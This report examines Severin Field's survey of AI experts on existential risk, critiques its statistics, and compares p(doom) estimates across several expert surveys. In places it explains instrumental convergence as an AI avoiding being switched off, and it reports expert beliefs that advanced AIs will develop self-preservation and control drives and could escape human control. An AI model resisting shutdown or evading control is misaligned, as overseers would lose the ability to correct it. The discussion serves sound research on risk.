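# Severin Field's survey of AI experts and the debate over why experts disagree about p(doom)

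## What did Field ask AI experts, and what did they answer?

P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Researchers, policymakers and company heads use it as shorthand for how dangerous they think AI is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that there is no standard method for calculating it. People also differ over which outcomes count as doom and what time period they mean.

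Experts' estimates of p(doom) span almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, considers the probability effectively zero. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has put it at 99%. His reason, according to the University of Louisville's *Q&A* (2024), is that humans could not control an AI far more intelligent than themselves. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) places the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the safety researcher Paul Christiano at about 50%.

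Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out what explains this spread, and reported the results in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He did the work during the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded it. The author's note to his *Humans could fall so far behind future AIs or AI augmented minds* (2026) describes him as a doctoral student and researcher at the University of Louisville's Cybersecurity Lab. Yampolskiy, who is at the top end of the spread, directs that lab, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prof. Roman Yampolskiy*.

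Field posted the paper as a preprint in January 2025, and its listing describes it as submitted to the journal *AI and Ethics*. Intelligibberish's blog post *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) calls the paper peer-reviewed in that journal, but dblp's *AI and Ethics, Volume 5* (2025) does not list it in any of the four issues from February to August 2025. A later issue may have carried it, perhaps with changes. The blog's claim remains unconfirmed, and the figures below are from the preprint.

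### The people and the questions

Earlier surveys, the largest of them by the research group AI Impacts, had asked experts when they expected human-level AI and how likely they thought a very bad outcome was. According to Field, none had measured how much respondents knew about AI safety research or which beliefs their scepticism was based on, and he wanted data on both.

Field emailed the questionnaire to 1,090 people and estimates that about 10% responded. Most of the people he emailed had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Around 100 were PhD students in machine learning, and roughly 20 were LinkedIn contacts. He also sent the survey to researchers in the ERA:AI fellowship, who make up most of the safety researchers in the sample. To qualify, a person needed at least a year of postgraduate experience in a machine-learning role or one peer-reviewed paper.

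Of the respondents, 66.3% were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% were safety researchers and 8.1% were in none of these groups. These percentages fit a total of 86 answers better than 111, and with 86 answers the safety group would be about eight people.

Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone in the survey as AI systems that are better at STEM research than the best human scientists, possibly with other advanced capabilities. He took the idea from Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and chose it because it sets a concrete threshold while allowing for different views of what such a system would be like.

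Respondents first rated how well they knew eight terms, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four terms came from machine learning: machine learning algorithms, logistic regression (a basic method for predicting which category something falls into), empirical risk minimization (choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data) and Markov random fields (a way to model how variables depend on one another). The other four came from literature reviews of AI safety. Field ordered each set from common to specialist knowledge.

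The best known of the safety terms is the AI alignment problem, the challenge of making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. The remaining three need more explanation:

- *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same subgoals. Self-preservation is the usual example. Whatever an agent is trying to achieve, it will probably achieve less of it after someone has switched it off, so almost any goal supplies a reason to avoid the switch.
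- *Scalable oversight* means methods for supervising and evaluating AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. The difficulty is that a supervisor who could not have done the work may also be unable to tell whether the work is good.
- *Coherent extrapolated volition* is the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed, instead of what people say they want today. Field classed it as highly specialised.

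Respondents next rated nine statements of belief on a five-point Likert scale, from strongly disagree (1) to strongly agree (5). The statements came from interviews that Vael Gates held in 2022 with around 100 AI experts, who were asked to respond to standard arguments for existential risk from AI. Field transcribed 42 of these interviews and used Claude, a large language model, to extract the main objections and counterarguments. He kept the top nine and reworded them as claims that a respondent could accept or reject, some favourable to safety concerns and some hostile. He sorted them using Yampolskiy's taxonomy, which separates objections about priority (such as that AGI is too distant to worry about) from technical objections about whether AGI or its dangers are feasible.

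The statements therefore reflect what machine-learning researchers said when pressed on the subject. They also share the framing of those interviews, in which the expert heard the argument for danger first and then responded to it.

The survey software then randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages to read. The first was an excerpt from Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook, summarising the fears about alignment. The second was Bill Joy's "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an older warning that focuses on other technologies. The third, from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, described a vivid near-future scenario. The fourth, used as a baseline, was a WIRED article by Will Knight about blocking malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents then rated the nine statements again. Only 87 of the 111 got past the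 reading into the final third of the survey.

Field also asked when humanity should build AGI. The four possible answers ran from "never" to "as fast as possible".

### The answers

The table shows the share of experts who agreed or strongly agreed with each statement before the reading, followed by the share who said they knew each safety term well or knew a fair amount about it.

| Statement or term | Share of respondents |
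|---|---|
| **Agreed or strongly agreed** | |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Some AIs, now or in the future, may be moral patients | 57% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
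| Future AIs will be tools without goals or drives of their own | 37% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 27% |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% |
| **Knew the term well or a fair amount** | |
| AI alignment problem | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 8% |

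Field presents the 77% (78% in the abstract) as the clearest point of agreement, but 43% called catastrophic risks overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them must have agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently think that researchers ought to be concerned about a risk and that the people who warn about it most loudly exaggerate it, so the 77% isn't the share of respondents who think catastrophe is likely.

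Safety researchers answered very differently from everyone else. Their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 out of 5, against 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Their average agreement that we can always turn AIs off was 1.29, against 2.93 for academics and 2.71 for people in industry. They were also more inclined to think that existing methods could lead to AGI (3.57, against 2.40 for academics). Field describes the belief that some AIs may be moral patients, beings whose own welfare matters, as crossing the usual divides, but safety researchers averaged a full point higher than academics on that question too. The sample included so few safety researchers that these averages are not very reliable.

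The abstract misstates one of the familiarity figures. It gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" instrumental convergence, and Intelligibberish repeats the claim, but 21% is the share who said they knew the term well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so about 37% claimed at least a little knowledge. The share who had at most heard of the term was 33% for the alignment problem, 58% for scalable oversight and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition.

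No respondents were unfamiliar with machine learning algorithms, and only 2% were unfamiliar with logistic regression. But 43% knew little or nothing about empirical risk minimization and 41% about Markov random fields, both larger shares than for the alignment problem. Safety researchers knew the harder machine-learning terms less well than the other respondents did.

### Two viewpoints

Field's main interpretation is that the answers form two clusters, which he identifies from the correlations between them. Experts in the first cluster saw AI as a "controllable tool". Those who thought that future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that we could always turn them off and that the catastrophic risks were overstated. They wanted AGI sooner and knew fewer AI safety terms. Experts in the second cluster saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent", closer to a new species than to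 a piece of software. Those who believed that advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control also tended to believe that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. This group knew the theoretical safety terms better and included more safety researchers and fewer engineers.

The two differ especially sharply on when to build AGI. Respondents who wanted it soon averaged 3.4 on the statement that we can always turn off badly behaved AIs, while those who wanted humanity never to build it averaged 1.8.

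Some of the written answers show the same split. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, one respondent named the idea that AI will eventually behave in a way that destroys humans, and another named the tendency to rule out catastrophe as impossible. A third thought the real danger lay with "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", which fits neither viewpoint very well. A fourth objected that the current approach does not lead to general AI.

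Field examined how familiarity with each safety term correlated with agreement with the belief statements. A correlation runs from -1 to 1, and a value near zero means that the two answers are barely related. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and calling catastrophic risks overstated was -0.23, so people who knew the term better were less likely to think the risks exaggerated. Similarly, 15% of respondents familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn the AI off, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% agreed that future AIs will be mere tools, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it.

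After the readings, respondents were slightly less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated and slightly more inclined to say that researchers should be concerned, but Field found no statistically significant effect. They rated Russell's excerpt the most plausible and convincing of the four. Several written criticisms were about extrapolation from past trends, which one respondent compared to assuming that Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, could continue for ever.

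### What Field concluded

The survey measures attitudes that plausibly accompany a high or low p(doom), such as whether respondents think the risks are overstated or an off switch would work. Despite the paper's title, it reports no probability of catastrophe from them. *The Economics of p(doom)*, a later paper, blurs this distinction. It summarises the survey as showing that disagreement on p(doom) follows partly from exposure to safety ideas, and it assigns a low p(doom) to the tool camp and a high one to the agent camp. Both assignments are reasonable guesses, but the survey contains no figures to confirm them.

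Field concludes that some of the disagreement comes from deeper differences in how experts conceive of AI. He also supports a cautious version of the unfamiliarity explanation, the claim that experts are unconcerned about AI catastrophe largely because they do not know the safety literature. He writes that some scepticism about AI safety "may stem more from unfamiliarity with research than disagreement with its premises", and cites as support the correlations and the 77% who thought that technical researchers should be concerned. He suggests that experts, like the public, may mostly have met cartoonish versions of the argument featuring the Terminator, rather than the technical literature. He also borrows Yampolskiy's comparison that a software developer is not necessarily an expert on cybersecurity. He recommends that people who want to communicate AI safety effectively begin by establishing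 its basic concepts.

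## Does the survey show that unfamiliarity with safety research explains low concern?

Field's advice to start by teaching the basic concepts makes sense if experts are unconcerned because they don't know those concepts. His data fit that explanation but don't establish it. The correlation he cites as his example is weak, and about seven safety researchers may account for most of it. The one part of the survey that could have tested cause and effect was too small to do so.

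No critique of the study appears to have been published as of October 2026. The objections below come mostly from the preprint's figures and from limitations Field lists. All the arithmetic is original to this report.

### How many people the figures rest on

Field acknowledges that 111 respondents is a small sample next to the largest surveys of AI experts. The comparisons relevant here rest on even fewer. The career percentages are consistent with 86 respondents, and the average ratings by career are consistent with a total of about 83: seven safety researchers, 55 academics, 14 people in industry and about seven others. Group sizes can be inferred this way because ratings are whole numbers, so a small group can produce only certain averages. For example, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, which is 11 divided by 7, and no whole number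 divided by 8, 9 or 10 rounds to 1.57.

Field estimates his response rate at 10%, which is, as he says, in line with similar surveys. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods gives rates of 15% for its own 2023 survey and 4% for another recent survey of researchers.

The larger worry, which Field concedes, is that experts already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond and sceptics less likely. He suggests that separating academics, industry staff and safety researchers may reduce this bias, but it can't remove the bias within each group. If the academics who replied were unusually interested in AI risk, the average for academics will still be skewed.

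Self-selection can also distort the link between knowledge and concern. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective. If well-read sceptics avoided Field's questionnaire for the same reason, the remaining sceptics would be less informed, and the link would look stronger than it is. But worried people who knew little of the literature may have been keen to answer, which would make the link look weaker. The survey does not show which effect was larger.

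### How strong is the link?

Field writes in his conclusion that a lack of familiarity with safety concepts "strongly correlated" with lower assessments of catastrophic risk. His example is a correlation of -0.23 between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and calling catastrophic risks overstated. Squaring that gives about 0.05, so a linear relationship with knowing the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in how overstated people think the risks are.

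With 83 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about -0.42 to about -0.02. The true correlation could be moderate or almost nothing.

The correlation was also one of at least 20, because Field compared four safety terms with five beliefs that he had sorted into "tool" and "agent" views. If none of the pairs were related, one in 20 would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, on average. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests and 83 people, a correlation would then have to reach about 0.33 in either direction to pass.

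Field could answer that several of his comparisons were statistically significant, and that the ones he describes in the text all point the same way. This supports his case, but less than it would if the comparisons were independent, because the same people answered every question and someone who has learned one of these terms has probably come across the others.

### What the safety researchers do to the correlation

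A small group that differs sharply from everyone else on two questions can create a correlation across the whole sample, even if the two answers are unrelated among the rest. The safety researchers could have had this effect, because they were far less likely than the others to call the risks overstated and presumably knew the safety terms much better.

How much such a group adds to the correlation depends on its share of the sample and on its distance from the others on both questions:

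contribution = share × (1 − share) × gap in familiarity × gap in belief

The gaps are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. Seven people out of 83 is a share of 0.084, so the first two terms multiply to about 0.077. On the belief question, the safety researchers averaged 1.57, compared with about 3.3 for academics and industry staff together. If the standard deviation was about 1.2 points, which is typical for a five-point scale, the safety researchers were nearly 1.5 standard deviations more concerned. They therefore contribute about -0.11 for each standard deviation by which their familiarity exceeds the others'.

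If these seven safety researchers scored two standard deviations higher on familiarity than the other respondents, they would produce nearly the whole correlation of -0.23. That gap is an assumption, and it would put them near the top of the familiarity scale while most other respondents had at most heard of the term. This seems plausible for people on an AI safety fellowship. Field could test it by recalculating the correlation without them. If the correlation stayed near -0.2 among academics and industry staff, this objection would fail.

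The percentages he reports have the same weakness. Of the respondents who knew scalable oversight, 15% (about three of 20) agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. None of the three can have been among the seven safety researchers, whose average rating of 1.29 means that their ratings added up to 9. The lowest possible rating was 1, so a single 4 or 5 would have brought the total to at least 10. If all seven knew the term, excluding them leaves 13 people, of whom three (23%) agreed. The gap with the less familiar group then narrows from 26 percentage points to 18, which could easily be chance with only 13 people on one side.

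The comparison for instrumental convergence is even weaker. About five of the 17 people who knew the term (29%) thought future AIs would be mere tools, compared with about 27 of the other 66 (41%). Because the groups are so small, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 36 points lower to 13 points higher among those who knew the term.

### Knowing the word and knowing the idea

Field asked experts how well they knew certain terms but didn't test their understanding, so the answers may not reliably show whether they knew the ideas behind those terms.

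About half the sample (51%) expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. But 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14% of the sample held the belief without really knowing the term. Field notes this contrast and lists the 51% among his points of consensus.

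Knowing the term "coherent extrapolated volition" is an even less certain test of familiarity with safety research. The term comes from a 2004 text by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and knowing it may mainly show that someone has spent time in the community around his work. A researcher could have read widely on how to make AI systems reliable without needing the term.

In Field's defence, someone can agree with a conclusion without knowing the argument for it, for example by expecting machines to preserve themselves because they do in films. Recognition of terms is also quick to measure, and he deliberately chose terms that ranged from common to specialist. He would have learned more from a short quiz on the arguments, but busy researchers might not have finished it.

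Field also cites the 77% of respondents who thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which he takes as a sign that sceptics mostly don't reject the premises of AI safety. But if 77% agreed and 63% barely knew instrumental convergence, then at least 40% of the sample thought researchers should be concerned while barely knowing one of the field's central concepts. This weakens the claim that people are unconcerned largely because they don't know the literature, although reading it might still make people somewhat more concerned.

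### Which comes first, the reading or the worry?

Even if the correlation is real and also holds among academics, concern could lead to knowledge rather than the reverse. People who worry about AI have more reason to read about alignment than people who think the risk is silly. The safety researchers are the clearest case, since Field recruited most of them through the fellowship that funded the study. They probably applied because AI risk already concerned them, and learned some of the vocabulary afterwards.

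A difference in intellectual taste could also produce both unfamiliarity with safety research and low concern. Field draws on a distinction between an engineering approach to AI safety, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a philosophical approach, which allows thought experiments about very advanced ones. A researcher who distrusts thought experiments will tend neither to read about instrumental convergence nor to be persuaded by it, and learning the term would not change that distrust. Field uses the distinction to interpret the two viewpoints he describes, but it is also an alternative to the unfamiliarity explanation.

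The same kind of inference can lead to the opposite conclusion. Field reports that concerned participants were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts, and the safety researchers knew the harder concepts less well than other respondents did. A sceptic could therefore argue, from the same kind of evidence, that concern about AI catastrophe may stem from unfamiliarity with machine learning.

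Field's best answer to this is the comparison he borrows from Yampolskiy between software developers and cybersecurity experts. He would say that knowledge of AI safety bears more directly on the question of catastrophe than knowledge of Markov random fields does. That may be right, but it is a judgement about which expertise counts, and the sceptics dispute it. Someone who thinks current methods can't lead to AGI will regard an understanding of those methods as the relevant expertise.

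Field says only that some scepticism "may stem more" from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. A correlation is enough to suggest that unfamiliarity may contribute to scepticism, but not that it contributes more than disagreement does, because the survey didn't measure how much of anyone's scepticism came from disagreement with the premises.

### Are there really two camps?

The analysis also doesn't establish that experts hold two opposed worldviews, "controllable tool" and "uncontrollable agent". Field reports no cluster analysis, which would test statistically whether people fall into separate groups. He sorted the beliefs himself and drew a network connecting them, using statements he had picked because they correlated strongly. A network drawn that way will show strong connections whatever the sample looks like.

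Correlated answers don't imply separate groups. Height and weight are correlated, for example, but people don't divide into a tall, heavy group and a short, light one. The same correlations would appear if experts were spread evenly from unworried to very worried. Evidence for two camps would be a gap in the middle of that range, with few experts holding mixed views.

Mixed views were common. Field counts "catastrophic risks are overstated" as a tool belief and "researchers should be concerned" as an agent belief, and at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. The belief that some AIs may be moral patients hardly correlated with the others.

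As evidence for two camps, Field cites experts' answers on when to build AGI. Those who wanted it built as fast as possible held very different technical beliefs from those who wanted it never to be built. But these were the two most extreme answers available, so we would expect a difference even if views varied gradually. The result shows that beliefs about control are correlated with preferences about speed. It leaves open whether experts hold two distinct worldviews or fall along a continuum.

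### Could the readings have settled it?

The short readings were the only part of the survey in which Field varied what people learned. If unfamiliarity keeps experts unconcerned, giving them the arguments should raise their concern, and random assignment would have ruled out other explanations. Opinions moved slightly in that direction, but Field found no statistically significant effect.

The survey split 87 people among four readings, so about 22 people read each one. With groups that size, a difference between two groups must be about 0.8 standard deviations, or roughly one point on the five-point scale, to have an 80% chance of being detected. Comparing how much each person changed is more sensitive because it removes the differences that existed beforehand. If people's first and second answers correlated at 0.8 (an assumption), the smallest detectable difference in change between two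 readings falls to about 0.5 standard deviations, which is still more than half a point. The survey would probably have missed a quarter-point shift, even though that would be a large effect for a text that takes less than five minutes to read.

Only Russell's excerpt on alignment, which about 22 people read, came close to testing whether unfamiliarity explains low concern, because it covered the ideas they supposedly didn't know.

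Experts responded similarly to very different texts, which Field takes as support for "robust, coherent and distinct worldviews". He adds that people may be defensive and find it hard to update. But with groups this small, similar responses would be likely even if one of the readings had worked moderately well. His interpretation also conflicts with the unfamiliarity explanation, because if experts keep their worldviews after encountering the arguments, unfamiliarity can't be the main reason for their views. He could reasonably reply that five minutes is no substitute for learning a field, but then the experiment provides very little evidence either way.

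### Experts who have read the literature and still disagree

Some critics know the literature. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, and at least two of the three reviewers read each one. They found bold claims that often lacked support, and many accounts in which the danger depended on machines becoming conscious or human-like. They concluded that attention should move from the worst conceivable outcome to how society builds and uses AI today.

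Field could fairly say that this isn't the literature he had in mind. Bareis and colleagues only included articles indexed in two academic databases, and they note that blogs, books and commentaries dominate the debate. The standard argument from instrumental convergence doesn't require consciousness. Bareis and colleagues are also three scholars, not a sample of AI researchers, so they show that informed scepticism exists but not how common it is.

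It is also easy to see how a person could accept most of the safety arguments and still have a low p(doom). *The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, divides the estimate into four probabilities:

- *p₁*: AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans arrives within the period.
- *p₂*: if it arrives, it takes over the key decisions.
- *p₃*: if it takes over, its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
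- *p₄*: if its goals are good at first, it still can't be corrected when they later turn out to be wrong.

Doom can then happen in two ways, through bad goals at the start or through good goals that go wrong later:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

One of the paper's illustrative scenarios sets the four values at 0.7, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.6, which gives 48%. Changing only the first value to 0.05 lowers the result to about 3%. A person with the lower estimate disagrees with the 48% scenario only about whether such AI is coming, not about takeover or misalignment.

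Views like this were common in Field's sample, at least when he ran the survey. About 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it. Learning the definition of instrumental convergence would give such a person no reason to expect AGI sooner. Safety researchers might answer that even distant AGI deserves attention now, because the research could take decades. That argument could change someone's view of what to work on, but it wouldn't raise the first probability.

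Two large expert documents that cite Field's preprint put more weight on missing evidence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025) drew on discussions among more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It notes that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is, and calls for better ways to assess the risk so that evidence and consensus can grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that experts disagree about which capabilities an AI would need to escape human control, and finds too little evidence to tell whether the behaviour of today's systems would scale up to that danger. If the evidence is that thin, people who have read all of it can still reach different estimates.

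### How an economics paper cites the finding

At least one citation overstates Field's claim. A footnote in the April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)* says that he "shows" that experts disagree partly because some have had more exposure to the main safety ideas than others. Field says only that this may be a cause, and he measured self-rated knowledge of four terms rather than exposure to the field's main ideas. It would be more accurate to say that experts who knew the term "instrumental convergence" better were slightly less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

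## How much of the disagreement depends on who is asked and how?

Field collected no estimates of p(doom), so the evidence on how much experts' estimates differ comes from other surveys. AI Impacts runs the main series, with rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The typical answer depends heavily on who is asked and somewhat on how the question is worded. But researchers who answer the same question still give figures ranging from 1% or less to 100%, which neither wording nor sampling explains.

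### The AI Impacts estimates

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 round of a survey, which covered 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues. The most general question about extinction risk was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026).

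AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports that the team emailed 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. On the general question, the median rose to 10% and the mean rose to 18.3%. Across all versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

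The doubling of the median exaggerates the change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% as soon as half the sample says 10% or more. About 47% gave such answers in 2023, across the different versions of the question, and 51% did in 2024, so a shift of four or five percentage points was enough to double the median.

The mean is higher than the median because the answers are skewed upward. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives the quartiles for December 2024 as 1%, 10% and 25%, with a tail reaching 100%. An answer can be at most 10 points below the median but up to 90 points above it. For example, five people answering 1%, 1%, 10%, 25% and 53% would have a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. The median is the better guide to a typical researcher, but it describes the group poorly because about half the sample answered either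 1% or less or 25% or more.

### Rewording the question

In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. Among those who got the general version, 47% put the chance at 10% or more. The share was 51% for a version about humans being unable to control advanced AI and 41% for a version limited to the next hundred years.

Extinction from loss of control over AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, because it is one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Yet the median estimate was 10% for loss of control and 5% for the general version. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The difference may also be due to chance, because different people answered each version and the gap isn't statistically significant for groups of this size.

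Every respondent also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst category was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. This is odd, because respondents were told to assume that such machines would exist, which should raise the estimate. My best guess is that the format lowered the mean, because people who must make five probabilities add up to 100% have less room for a very high number on one of them.

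Wording had a much larger effect on dates. According to Portfolio, researchers in the 2024 round put a 50% chance on machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. For every occupation, the date was 2098. Since occupations consist of tasks, the dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues found an even wider gap in 2023 (2047 and 2116) and could not explain it. One possible reason is that respondents to the occupations question first had to think about particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last automated. Only the tasks question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

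Even for tasks alone, people who named the year when the probability would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while people who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

These dates affect any p(doom) that has a deadline. In Growiec and Prettner's formula, the probability that very capable AI arrives multiplies everything else. That probability is above one half by 2050 based on the answers about tasks, but below one half based on the answers about occupations. Field's background section gives an outdated expected date of 2061, which he attributes to the 2023 round but is the 2016 result.

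### Asking different people

The Harvard paper allows a fairly direct comparison because it adapted the general AI Impacts question for people attending a public event. Their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median in 2023. The authors attribute the difference mainly to who chose to attend, although they also changed the wording slightly, offered ranges instead of a blank box and asked more than two years later.

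People who work on existential risk are also much more worried than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed its attendees, and 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields agreed to share their answers. Their median p(doom) was 25% and their mean was 34%. The organisers acknowledged that such a group consists mostly of people who already think the danger deserves attention.

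The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a standing panel of experts about a different outcome, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table shows how much the definitions vary.

| Respondents | Outcome | Period or condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | No deadline | 5% |
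| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | No deadline | 10% |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | "Unimpeded" added to the wording | 40–60% |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% |
| Expert panel, mid-2026 | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | By 2100, if AI progress to 2030 is slow | 2% |
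| Expert panel, mid-2026 | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity | By 2100, if AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 10% |

The safety leaders' figure in the table is two and a half times the panel's, but the two aren't directly comparable because the groups were asked different questions. The panel's outcome is less severe than extinction, but it excludes a permanent loss of control in which few people die. The leaders' figure covers every cause, and they didn't have to assume rapid progress.

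The two rows for the panel are easier to compare because the same experts estimated the same outcome under two scenarios. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant by 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical work. The median was five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. As in Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, expecting slower progress is enough to give someone a much lower p(doom).

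Experts give much higher probabilities when the threshold for "catastrophe" is lower. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an MIT study of 272 experts in which catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts judged 18 of 24 types of risk more than 10% likely to cause harm on that scale by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which defined catastrophe as a much deadlier event, gave it a 1% chance by the same year, even with rapid AI progress.

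Journalists and campaigners often omit these distinctions. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) quotes Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describing the median view in the AI Impacts survey as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". But the survey question also covered futures in which humans survive but are disempowered. One of the safety leaders put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, so leaving out disempowerment would change that person's answer.

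Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts authors think their own sample underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which publish less at these venues than they used to. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical about explosive growth than those at frontier labs. If people who expect explosive growth also worry more, a sample with more lab staff would give higher estimates of p(doom).

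### Did worried researchers reply more often?

Critics of the AI Impacts series suspect that its questions and respondents are biased towards alarm. Dietterich complained to Scientific American that some questions made respondents assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He is right about the question with five outcomes, but the general extinction question didn't include that assumption, and its median answer in 2023 was also 5%.

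Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts left the main AI ethics conferences out of its survey. She also suspected that busy senior people would ignore the invitation, as she did, leaving more junior respondents. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes. They expanded from two venues to six in 2023 and opinion changed little, but none of the added venues specialised in ethics, so they have no comparable answer to her point about the ethics conferences.

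Katja Grace, who leads the series, defends it in the AI Impacts FAQ. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, and the team paid respondents to attract people with no particular interest in the subject. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit when they saw the word "extinction". She also found that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5%, the same as respondents overall.

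That last result is good evidence that safety enthusiasts didn't produce the median, but it can't show how many sceptics stayed away. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll in which about 10% of non-respondents may have declined because of their opinions. Suppose all of these people would have answered zero and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents. With a 15% response rate, the missing sceptics would be 8.5% of everyone invited, and the true median would fall at about the 45th percentile of the answers AI Impacts received. Grace says this percentile was still 5%. So the median would stay the same even if a fair number of sceptics had declined, provided the other non-respondents are like the people who replied.

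### Why only 3% name it as their main worry

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026), a survey from University College London, asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk, which seems at first to contradict the findings above.

In the summer of 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people chosen at random from a list of 165,226 who had written AI preprints, without offering payment. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys, or about 4% of the people emailed, which matches the response rate AI Impacts quotes. The team's own figure of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey.

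One researcher drew up provisional topics from a tenth of the 3,718 written answers, and the team refined these topics before coding all the answers. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Another 4% were in a separate category for alignment and control, so the 3% leaves out some people whose main worry is a topic of AI safety research. When asked about the overall balance, 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or equalled its risks.

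A person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. In its headline "Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse", Intelligibberish confuses a person's greatest worry with all their worries. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey were also more concerned about disinformation when asked similar questions. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 round, 83% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while fewer than half said so about powerful AI with badly set goals.

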